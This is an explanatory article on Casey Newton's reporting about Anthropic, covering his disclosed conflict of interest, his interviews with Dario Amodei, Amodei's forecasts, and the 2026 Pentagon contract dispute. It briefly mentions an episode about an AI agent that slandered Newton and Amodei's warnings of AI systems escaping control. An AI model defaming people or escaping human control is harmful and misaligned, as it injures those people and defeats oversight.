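# Casey Newton's reporting on Anthropic and his interviews with Dario Amodei

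## Newton, Anthropic and the disclosed conflict of interest

Casey Newton is an American technology journalist. He writes Platformer, a subscriber-funded newsletter on technology and AI, and hosts the podcast Machine Gods with Kevin Roose, a former New York Times columnist. He covers Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and has interviewed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on air. Anthropic says it builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of its time, to make the technology safer. Newton's fiancé is a software engineer there, which Newton discloses at the top of his AI columns. Readers who rely on his reporting to judge Anthropic have to decide how much the relationship matters.

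Newton covered social media before AI. He worked at the technology site The Verge from 2013 to 2020, for much of that time as its Silicon Valley editor. His biographical page, *Casey Newton*, lists his subjects there as content moderation, the governance of platforms and the labour practices of large technology companies. He founded Platformer in October 2020, and it now has more than 200,000 weekly readers. He has written in Platformer that he reports scoops when he can get them and writes news analysis the rest of the time. Much of his work on Anthropic is therefore argument and judgement, which a writer's leanings can influence more than they can a plain news report.

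The turn to AI was partly an accident of timing. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalls that he and Roose pitched their New York Times podcast in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency. Hard Fork launched in the autumn of 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later, and AI soon became the show's main subject. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appeared regularly, and the hosts asked them how they planned to build their systems safely. The show ended in September 2026. Its successor, which NPR (2026) announced as a twice-weekly "video-first" programme, began in October.

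### Anthropic and its founding thesis

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario had led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. He has since said the group left because they expected models to keep improving as developers put more computing power into training them, but didn't think scale alone would make the models safe. They believed developers also had to work on alignment, which tries to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. Dario said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive and that the group preferred to try its own.

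Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, admits to having been slow to take Anthropic seriously as a business. OpenAI already seemed more interested in avoiding the end of the world than in shipping products, and Anthropic, which had broken away from it, was even more cautious and less commercial. Roose and Newton (2026), in *Machine Gods*, recall a staff of fewer than 200 in a cramped office who treated business as an afterthought. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, notes that it was the first dedicated frontier AI lab to go public.

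Anthropic's founding thesis is that powerful AI is dangerous but probably coming soon whoever builds it, so safety-minded developers should be at the front. The methods are public, and many well-funded groups are using them. Nobody yet knows how to train such systems to behave well reliably. Safety researchers need frontier models to study, because some failures appear only in the most capable models, and some safety techniques work only on models good enough to follow complicated instructions or criticise their own answers. Those models cost enormous sums to train, so a lab needs products and investors. By building them, the lab can see dangerous capabilities early, warn others about them, and gain some influence over the standards that rivals and lawmakers adopt.

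This argument assumes that AI is coming anyway, and critics reply that Anthropic is one of the reasons it is coming so fast. Each better model it releases gives competitors a reason to spend more and ship sooner, which leaves everyone less time to solve the safety problems. OpenAI is an awkward precedent. Its founders set out in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the companies then in the lead, Google above all. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build it more responsibly than OpenAI did, and both times the field gained another competitor. The critics add that the revenue that pays for safety research also gives the company a reason not to slow down.

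Anthropic answers that abstaining would barely slow the others and would leave the frontier to people who care less about the risks. It can point to some restraint, since it had trained a first version of Claude by spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but did not release a Claude model to the public until March 2023. It also argues that good practice spreads, an effect Amodei calls a "race to the top". In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released comparable documents within a year.

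The evidence only partly supports this reply. The imitation did happen, but a similar document at a rival does not show that the rival's models became safer. The restraint of 2022 is real evidence about a small company with no product on the market, but weaker evidence about a listed company with shareholders. Both sides of the argument also depend on how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have moved if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can measure.

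By 2026 some of the criticism had shifted from the race to the company's motives. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. That June, on On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant treated the "ethical AI company" image as successful positioning that was paying off in a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Thompson's charge is harder to investigate because it doesn't depend on bad faith. A company that sincerely believes it is the safe one could make the same self-serving choices as a cynical one, and its staff would honestly vouch for them.

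The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with bold stands, some of them costly, and with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. He writes that it makes very good models, which is "not entirely a good thing". He thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the safety problem is. If solving it mostly takes care and competent operations, Anthropic has a decent chance. If it takes much more than that, the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

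Journalists can check whether Anthropic keeps its published commitments and what it does when safety costs it money, though they cannot settle how hard alignment is. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) calls AI companies flawed messengers on existential risk (the risk that AI kills all humans or permanently ends their control over their future) because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit them. Readers may fairly ask about Newton's own interests as well.

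### The ethics policy

Newton addresses conflicts of interest in Platformer's *Ethics policy*, which he updated on 21 February 2026. It has one set of rules for everyone at the publication and another for him. Platformer takes no payment for coverage, turns down paid consulting and speaking work at companies it covers, does not let those companies advertise, and pays its own way to their events. Newton himself holds no individual stocks, even in companies he doesn't write about. He has retirement accounts that invest in a wide range of shares, but he does not control what they hold. An undated and apparently older copy of the policy has the same stock ban and does not mention Anthropic, so he seems not to have written the ban with this conflict in mind.

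The Anthropic clauses begin with dates. His partner started work there in January 2025, and the two became engaged in February 2026. According to Newton, his partner found the job and applied for it independently of him, and Anthropic did not know about the relationship during the application process. The policy then sets these limits:

- His partner will not pass him confidential information about the company.
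- His partner will not be a source for his reporting. Newton adds that his partner's own work lies outside his core focus on product and policy.
- The couple live together and share household expenses, and otherwise keep separate finances.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the limits on information and sourcing rest on the word of two people, as such promises nearly always do. The clause on finances is also narrower than it may sound. Two people who share household bills each have some stake, though a modest one, in the other's salary, and Anthropic pays one of these salaries. Separate bank accounts also don't remove the personal conflict, which is probably larger, because when Newton writes a harsh column about Anthropic, he is criticizing his fiancé's employer.

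Readers can check whether Newton follows his disclosure rule. He emails the policy to every new subscriber and links to it on the home page and in each edition. He also promises a link at the top of any column that mainly concerns Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even when the column never mentions Anthropic. Including competitors is sensible, since a writer can help a company by being hard on its rivals. *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (Newton, 2026), a column about Meta, applies the rule to a competitor and opens with "My fiancé works at Anthropic". His farewell to Hard Fork the week before carried the same notice, adapted for a column that only "mentions AI".

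Newton appears to have omitted the notice at least once. *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) opens without it, though much of the long post is about how the press should cover AI companies and the warnings that come from their staff. Perhaps Newton counts the post as an announcement rather than a column, but the farewell was also largely about a podcast and included the notice.

Podcasts are a bigger gap, because the disclosure policy covers the newsletter and has no equivalent for audio. Newton told Hard Fork listeners in February 2026 that he was engaged and where his fiancé worked. But on 20 November, the day after the stock market listing, NPR aired a segment in which he and Roose looked back on Anthropic's early days. Its written summary does not mention the relationship, so listeners depended on what the hosts told them on air. This will matter more from early 2027,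 when Machine Gods is due to reach public radio stations and many people who have never subscribed to Platformer. The show also has outside funders. *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), a summary of the launch post, lists Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and includes the hosts' pledge that funders will not influence editorial decisions.

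On the day of the listing, Palazzolo predicted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many of the company's employees would become millionaires, if not billionaires. Newton's stock ban applies only to himself, and the February policy does not cover any shares his fiancé may hold or indicate whether his fiancé has any. Newton is much more explicit about his own stock options in Vox Media, the parent company of The Verge. He tells readers that he would benefit financially if Vox were sold or went public, and that he will repeat the disclosure whenever he writes about Vox as an institution. A similar disclosure about Anthropic would close the gap, even without amounts. The question would arise again if the couple married, because California law by default treats what either spouse earns during a marriage as belonging to both.

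The latest known version of the policy dates from February 2026. Newton promises to update it "whenever circumstances warrant it". The listing seems to be such a circumstance, so he may have updated it since.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

Newton faced published criticism for being too close to the industry before the conflict of interest arose. In late 2024, shortly before his partner started at Anthropic, he wrote a column against AI sceptics, drawing in part on a file of news stories about how people were already using the technology. The critic Paris Marx replied in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that the stories were overwhelmingly positive, that many did not show what Newton suggested, and that he was collecting confirmation for something he already wanted to believe. Marx saw the same bias towards industry claims across technology journalism.

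Events have favoured Newton's view that the technology was real. By October 2026 he and Roose could write about software solving decades-old mathematical problems in an afternoon. That does not answer the complaint about how he picked his evidence, but the complaint has limited bearing on Anthropic, since a person can believe both that AI is powerful and that Anthropic is reckless with it. The dates count against the idea that the relationship turned Newton from a sceptic into a believer. They are compatible with the less flattering possibility that he was already inclined to believe the industry's claims and the relationship gave him a personal reason to keep doing so.

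No sustained published critique of the conflict itself has surfaced, nor has a reply by Newton to one, although passing remarks may well exist. He ends the policy by asking readers how he might improve the disclosure.

Readers who know about Newton's fiancé can ask what evidence Newton offers for a favourable judgement of Anthropic, and give the judgement little weight if it rests on his impression of the people there. But they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount what he writes, because a writer who knows that readers are watching for softness might overcorrect and be harder on the company than the facts deserve.

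The notice also cannot show whether the relationship affected his choice of subject or his tone. Platformer's list of columns from late November 2025 to late January 2026 has 16 entries, about half of them on AI. The one filed under Anthropic is about five useful things Newton had built. The one filed under OpenAI is about what that company's turn towards engagement and growth means for building AI safely. The difference could reflect bias, but it could also reflect the excitement about Anthropic's coding tool that winter and OpenAI's tenth anniversary, which was a natural moment to take stock of the company. Two columns are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

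A count of every column before and after January 2025 would be better evidence, but still imperfect. Anthropic became one of the most valuable companies in the world over the same period, so any writer's coverage of it would have changed. The count would also leave out columns that Newton decided not to write.

Newton's need for scoops also gives him an incentive that no disclosure line covers. Looking back on his first five years of running the newsletter, he wrote in Platformer that revenue follows scoops fairly closely and that he had been getting fewer of them. He needs people inside companies to talk to him, so he has a reason to stay on decent terms with OpenAI and Google as much as with Anthropic.

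Evidence that does not depend on Newton's judgement protects readers best. This includes documents, results that others can check, and testimony from people with no tie to Anthropic, such as the outside experts he consulted on Claude Mythos, the model whose release the company restricted in April 2026.

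## The Hard Fork interviews with Dario Amodei

Newton and Roose interviewed Amodei on Hard Fork in July 2023 and again in February 2025. No later interview with him on Hard Fork or Machine Gods has surfaced, though there may have been one. The description of the November 2026 segment in which Roose and Newton looked back on Anthropic's early days does not list him as a guest. The hosts share the questioning, so an interview is weaker evidence of Newton's judgement than a column he wrote alone. Newton's relationship to Anthropic had also changed by the second interview, because his partner had joined the company a few weeks earlier, in January 2025.

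### July 2023: building what he fears

The New York Times published the first interview, *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety*, on 21 July 2023. The 72-minute episode also covered a Netflix show called "Deep Fake Love". The hosts talked to Amodei about his anxiety over AI and why it is so difficult to build safely. The main paradox was that he feared the technology he was building.

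Before the interview, Roose had spent time inside Anthropic for a New York Times article that month and found that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations there. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, he compared himself to a food writer at a trendy new restaurant whose kitchen staff only want to discuss food poisoning. Some employees compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Any credit for finding the paradox therefore belongs to Roose at least as much as to Newton.

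Amodei's answer to it is Anthropic's founding thesis. His forecasts are easier to check than that argument, and he was making them in public that month. Eleven days before the episode, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported his warning about losing control of AI systems. Four days after the episode, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people can't find in textbooks or with a search engine. That put the forecast's deadline between July 2025 and July 2026.

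### February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and biological weapons

Amodei returned on 28 February 2025 for an episode that The New York Times (2025) billed as "Surviving the A.I. Endgame". Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet four days earlier. The model's main new feature was extended thinking. When a user turns it on, the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, which takes more time and computing power but gives better results on hard problems. At the time, OpenAI sold its reasoning models separately from its ordinary ones, while Anthropic put both modes into one model. Amodei told the hosts that rivals had trained their reasoning models mostly on mathematics and competitive programming, and that Anthropic had aimed for practical work instead.

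His most testable claim in the interview was that there was a "substantial probability" that Anthropic's next model, or one within three to six months, would seriously increase the risk of misuse, especially in biology. If it did, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy would require stronger safeguards. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's rules for biology laboratories. Bloomberg Businessweek explained the two relevant levels in a 2025 profile of Amodei. An ASL-2 model might describe how to make a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a search engine would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one.

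The hosts repeated the time frame, pointed out that competitors would presumably reach the same level, and asked what the world should do in practice. He replied that it wouldn't be a huge change at first, and would be more like a new threat that law enforcement has to learn about than the end of the world. The follow-up was useful because without it listeners could have taken the warning to mean much more or much less than he intended. He still gave no number, and "substantial probability" could mean 20% or 80%.

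According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei in mid-February, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model might help people create bioweapons. The company's frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz. Its members took over a hotel room and ran tests with biosecurity experts from Gryphon Scientific while Amodei joined by video. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on time. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was still at ASL-2, and Anthropic released it a little late.

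The story counts in Anthropic's favour, since Amodei called the delay "painful" and the company was raising billions of dollars at the time. But it is modest evidence, because the delay lasted only days, the test results allowed the company to sell its product, and much of the account comes from Amodei himself. In the same profile he conceded, "You can't really fight the market head-on", which is roughly what critics of the founding thesis had been saying.

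### China and the Paris summit

The interview also covered the AI arms race with China. Amodei had set out his views a month earlier in an essay about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had alarmed American investors. He argued that DeepSeek's low costs fit the normal fall in AI prices, so they did not show that US limits on chip exports had failed. He also argued that the most powerful systems would still need enormous numbers of chips, and that the limits could determine whether China matched the United States in 2026 and 2027.

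Amodei also had a safety complaint about DeepSeek. In an interview for the podcast ChinaTalk, Schneider (2025) asked him about DeepSeek generating information about bioweapons, and about whether export controls fit with his belief that AI will broadly help humanity. The second question is harder for him because he wants developers to take more care but also wants democracies to stay ahead, which is the reason other executives give for going faster. He argues that a shortage of chips in China would give American labs a lead, and that they could use part of it to work on safety. It is unclear whether they would. Anthropic also benefits when the US government holds back a competitor, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this position even if it is right.

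The AI Action Summit in Paris had taken place earlier that month, the third in a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Anthropic published a statement that thanked the French government but called the summit a "missed opportunity". The company wanted governments to measure the dangers of AI and its effects on jobs, and to make sure labs were transparent about their safety plans. Amodei was blunter on Hard Fork, saying the summit had felt like a trade show and had lost the spirit of Bletchley Park.

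He then told public officials and company leaders that people would look back on their words in 2026 and 2027. In the part of the answer that Reece (2025) transcribed, Amodei said that "some people are going to look like fools" and that his thinking was driven partly by not wanting to be one of them. Reece, a software developer, thought Amodei came across as the most level-headed of the AI chief executives.

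The remark is hard to judge because, in the passage Reece quotes, Amodei names nobody and does not explain what would make them fools. He could have meant people who expected AI progress to stall, who already look wrong, or people who thought the dangers were overblown, whom no catastrophe has yet proved wrong. He also spoke as if only the people he was criticizing could end up embarrassed, though someone who warns of an upheaval by 2027 will look foolish too if it doesn't arrive.

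### The optimism of "Machines of Loving Grace"

Four months before the interview, in October 2024, Amodei had published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay about how good the future could be if AI goes well. He avoids the term artificial general intelligence and writes about "powerful AI", which he defines by what it can do:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
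- It can use a computer in all the ways a person working remotely can, and can direct laboratory equipment or robots through one.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- Its developer can run millions of copies at once, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, separately or together.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

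Amodei discusses biology in the most detail. He has a doctorate in biophysics and argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, produce much of the field's progress. Talented people make those discoveries, so millions more talented researchers should make many more of them. But cells and animals grow at their own pace, and clinical trials take years however clever the designer is. He therefore expects progress to speed up about ten times, not the thousand times that a naive reading of "millions of geniuses" might suggest. At that rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He expects the results to include cures for nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and eventually a doubling of the human lifespan.

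Amodei is less sure about the future of work, which he calls "fuzzier and harder to predict in advance". He expects AI to eventually replace most human labour, which might leave people living on a universal basic income.

These hopes are consistent with his warnings. In July 2025 he told the Big Technology Podcast, according to a transcript on The Singju Post, that he feels obliged to warn about the risks because the world could be so good if people get everything right. The hopes and the warnings assume that powerful AI is coming soon, so someone who doubts that has reason to doubt both.

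The New York Times billed the February 2025 interview as covering Amodei's "hopes and fears" for the next two years. That is a fair way to introduce him to a general audience, but it can lead a conversation to skip the question of whether his forecast is right. The episode's tagline, "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens", has the same problem, because "when" implies that it will happen.

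He bases the timing mostly on extrapolation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he describes models going from high-school level to undergraduate level to the beginnings of PhD level in successive years, and extends the trend. This is a reasonable way to forecast something that has been improving steadily, but it can't show when the improvement will stop, and education levels are a loose measure of what a machine can do at work.

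### "The Adolescence of Technology" and the Oppenheimer item

Amodei published the darker companion essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", on 26 January 2026. Its roughly 20,000 words cover AI systems that escape control, people who use AI for mass destruction or to seize power, and economic upheaval. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as doubting that a biological attack would come as soon as one became widely possible, but seeing a serious risk of a major one over a few years, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". He also writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and he counts AI companies among the dangers, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say.

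AI already helps write the code for new AI systems. In a passage of the essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei writes that the point where one generation "autonomously builds the next" may be only one to two years away. This prospect, called recursive self-improvement, is one reason he thinks time is short.

Reviewers disagreed about which parts of Amodei's essay were worth reading. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, but more for its remedies than its warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought it was good in many respects and consistent with what Amodei had said before, but had objections. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, criticized the warnings in *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*.

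Newton's newsletter, Platformer, covered the essay in the same week. The subtitle of *When murder becomes a meme* mentions an item on "Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer moment", which follows a main column about a killing in Minneapolis. The column is on Newton's author page, but someone else may have written the shorter item, so its judgement of the essay should not be credited to him without checking. The pairing with Minneapolis was apt, planned or not, because Amodei himself linked the essay to "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota" and to the need to protect democracy, as Transformer reported.

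The Atlantic used the same phrase that March for a different article, about the military's use of Anthropic's technology. AI the News That's Fit to Prompt's *Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026) summarises that article, which readers searching for the Platformer item can easily find by mistake.

The comparison with Oppenheimer was not unique to Amodei by then. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* mentions that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had likened building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. It quotes "Humanity needs to wake up" from Amodei's essay as another example of alarm among the people in charge. The quotation is fair evidence of what they believe, or at least of what they are willing to put in writing, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

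### How the forecasts have fared

The February 2025 forecast about biological risk came true on schedule, at least by Anthropic's own measure. On 22 May 2025, less than three months after the interview, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters that block dangerous biological questions and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require the safeguards, but applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic made the forecast, ran the tests and declared the result, so a sceptic would need independent evidence.

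*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either AI models or ordinary internet searches. The tasks were steps in producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but again not by enough to rule out chance.

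A month earlier, Amodei had given a more worrying estimate in "The Adolescence of Technology", where he wrote that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in some relevant areas. The two findings can both be true. Anthropic's trials had scored people's written plans for acquiring a weapon, and a good plan doesn't help much if the person following it can't keep the cell cultures alive. So few people in either group of the laboratory trial finished that it could have missed a real effect, and the models have improved greatly since. Still, the laboratory trial is the better test of what a novice could have done in 2025, and it suggests that Amodei's Senate forecast was too early. The absence of an attack is weaker evidence, because he never predicted an immediate one. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos because it was worried about hacking,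 not biology.

Ten days after the Hard Fork interview, Amodei made a bolder forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He later complained to Bloomberg Businessweek that people had taken the remark out of context, since he had also said that humans would still decide what to build. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, a year after his six-month deadline and at the company where one would expect the change first. He was wrong about the date and breadth of the change, but much closer than the people who mocked his forecast.

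The "country of geniuses" has no agreed test. Anthropic's statement on the Paris summit gave its arrival date as possibly 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Amodei whether he stood by the earlier dates. According to a transcript from A Letter a Day, he replied that he didn't think they would turn out to be "that far off". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and was on stage with him, was more cautious. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) records Hassabis's estimate as a 50% chance of human-level abilities by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* said Amodei thought the country of geniuses was "just a few years away". If the podcast's wording is accurate, his estimate had moved slightly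 later.

By December 2026 AI systems met part of his definition. In November they had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859, which is surely work worthy of a major prize. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, matched or beat a human professional on only 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The best system had managed 2.5% a year earlier, so Amodei could still turn out to be right in 2027. He expects the decades of compressed biology to follow powerful AI, so nobody can judge that prediction yet.

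Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe has hardly changed. In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), released in June, he put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10% to 25%, the same range he gave for a civilization-scale catastrophe on a podcast in 2023. In September he told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "We need to slow down." Only a collapse could show that the range was too low, and a safe decade would not show that it was too high. But three years of safety research and rapid progress should have moved it up or down, and he has not clearly explained why they didn't.

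## The Pentagon dispute and the Claude Mythos release

Anthropic lost a $200 million military contract in February 2026 because it refused new terms, and in April it kept its most capable model off the market. These decisions put money at risk, so they are better evidence of how seriously the company takes its principles than Amodei's interviews and essays, which cost it little. The decisions also won Anthropic admiration and probably customers. Newton covered both episodes closely and had to judge how much those benefits should count against the company.

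### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed the contract in the summer of 2025 and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* quotes a Pentagon memo that required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. The new wording would replace each company's own usage policy. Google, OpenAI and xAI reportedly agreed to it. Anthropic asked for two exceptions barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without human supervision.

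Anthropic worried about surveillance because the law already allows so much of it. Federal agencies can legally buy data on millions of Americans from commercial brokers, and a model like Claude could sort through it on a scale that no human staff could manage. Newton pointed out in Platformer's *What is OpenAI going to do when the truth comes out?*, in early March, that Amodei's main objection on weapons is that current models aren't reliable enough. He also noted that Anthropic had taken part in a competition to develop voice controls for drones. Because the main objection is about reliability, Anthropic could drop its refusal on weapons as the models improve.

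The Pentagon held that, as the user, it was responsible for making sure its use of Claude was legal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's limits to telling the military it couldn't use a certain aircraft for a mission. His department threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", as the government had done with China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky Lab. Losing the contract would hardly hurt a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, but the label could, because firms such as Amazon would have to keep Claude away from anything connected with their military work.

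### Newton's reading of the dispute

On 20 February, in Hard Fork's *The Pentagon vs. Anthropic + An A.I. Agent Slandered Me* (2026), Newton asked Roose whether Anthropic was "actually really happy" to be in this fight. He compared it with the company's Super Bowl advertisement, which said that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude, and suggested that refusing surveillance and "murder bots" would make competitors look similarly bad. Roose thought Anthropic had reasoned the same way, and that the fight would probably benefit the company if it lost only the contract.

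Newton found it "quite chilling" that Anthropic's competitors Google, OpenAI and xAI seemed ready to sign, and he suspected that this would be the bigger story. Roose told listeners he was on Anthropic's side but was "very uncomfortable" with having one company's usage policy stand between Americans and mass surveillance. A summary published with the transcript attributes that remark to Newton, apparently by mistake.

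Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon might apply the label or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for compelling factories to make munitions. Choo and Markianos (2026), in *Following*, covered the dispute for Platformer that day. Newton's own Platformer column, *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, came two days later. He argued that there are essentially no federal laws on military AI, so "all lawful use" amounts to permission to do almost anything. He cited a lawsuit by three unions to show that surveillance was an immediate concern. The unions allege that the government uses AI to scan social media for speech it considers hostile, including posts by visa holders and permanent residents.

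The best argument against Anthropic is that nobody elected Amodei. Ben Thompson made it in his newsletter Stratechery, asking what standard should apply if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Newton had already given a partial answer, that Congress has set no limits for anyone to defer to, and he ended his column by asking it to set some. In March he also quoted Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts expert, as saying that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time". This suggests that Anthropic's request was fairly ordinary, though it doesn't give the company a democratic mandate.

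Newton overstated the demand in one place. He wrote that President Trump believed the government could coerce Anthropic "into making a version of Claude that kills people" without human control. Six days earlier, Roose had reported that the military wanted different terms, not a special version of the model. The ultimatum may have changed that, but Newton gave no evidence of this in the column.

Newton also criticized Anthropic, calling it "not a perfect protagonist" and saying it had pursued military contracts aggressively, even after Trump's re-election. He thought the dispute exposed the limits of the "race to the top" in safety standards that Anthropic hoped for. The Pentagon badly wanted Anthropic's model, yet three rivals had reportedly accepted the terms Anthropic refused. This damages the company's founding thesis more than a complaint about its motives would, because the thesis depends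 on influencing rivals.

In Hard Fork's *Is A.I. Eating the Labor Market?* (2026), released on the day of the deadline, Newton pointed out that the government was contradicting itself by threatening both to drive customers away from Claude as a danger and to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. He expected Amodei to hold firm and said that "in some sort of strange way, like this is the fight that they wanted", because it had finally made AI safety a main issue in public policy. Roose called it a great marketing campaign.

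### OpenAI's deal and the court order

Amodei refused, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. That Friday afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to apply the label and that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks that night. Goldman (2026) described this sequence in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon just hours after Trump orders*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the agreement contained the same two red lines.

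Newton didn't believe what Altman had told the public. In Hard Fork's *At the Pentagon, OpenAI is In and Anthropic Is Out* (2026), which he and Roose recorded the next morning, he explained that buying data from brokers is legal and "functionally equivalent" to surveillance. A contract could therefore ban illegal surveillance and change very little. He feared that Altman had misled people through either naivety or deception. But his case relied partly on Amodei's account of the talks, in which the Pentagon had offered Anthropic similar concessions with legal wording that made them useless. Amodei was a party to the dispute and ran the company where Newton's fiancé works, so listeners had reason to want more evidence.

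The March column had better evidence. Newton cited a report in The Verge that OpenAI's terms were much softer than the ones Anthropic had sought, and one in The Atlantic that the Pentagon had qualified its promises to Anthropic with phrases such as "as appropriate". He also used Tillipman's analysis of what would happen if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use, a question the published part of the contract left open. By then Altman had admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would add restrictions on surveillance. Newton wrote that these improvements seemed meaningful, but he still predicted that the deal would permit far more than OpenAI was telling people. Outsiders can't check that prediction without the full contract.

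Anthropic gained from the dispute almost immediately. Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the rate of ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300%. Willison (2026) quotes an essay in which the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the leading models perform about equally well, so a reputation as the moral provider has market value. They are probably right, but that doesn't prove that Anthropic refused in order to increase sales. Amodei knew about the threats when he turned the Pentagon down, and he had no way to predict how many customers would come.

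The Pentagon formally applied the label on 5 March. According to AEI, Anthropic was the first American company to receive it. On 7 April Newton reported that a judge had temporarily blocked the designation from taking effect while the case continued. The judge had not made a final ruling on whether the label was lawful, and later decisions may have changed its status.

### The dropped commitment to pause

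On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but version 3 replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

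In a few sentences of his 26 February column, Newton wrote that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had in effect described the old pledge as unilateral disarmament. Newton acknowledged that the company had made new pledges, but concluded that a promise from leading labs not to build such models, "one of the most effective tools we once had", was now "definitively off the table". Roose brought up the change on the podcast and said he understood it to be separate from the Pentagon dispute.

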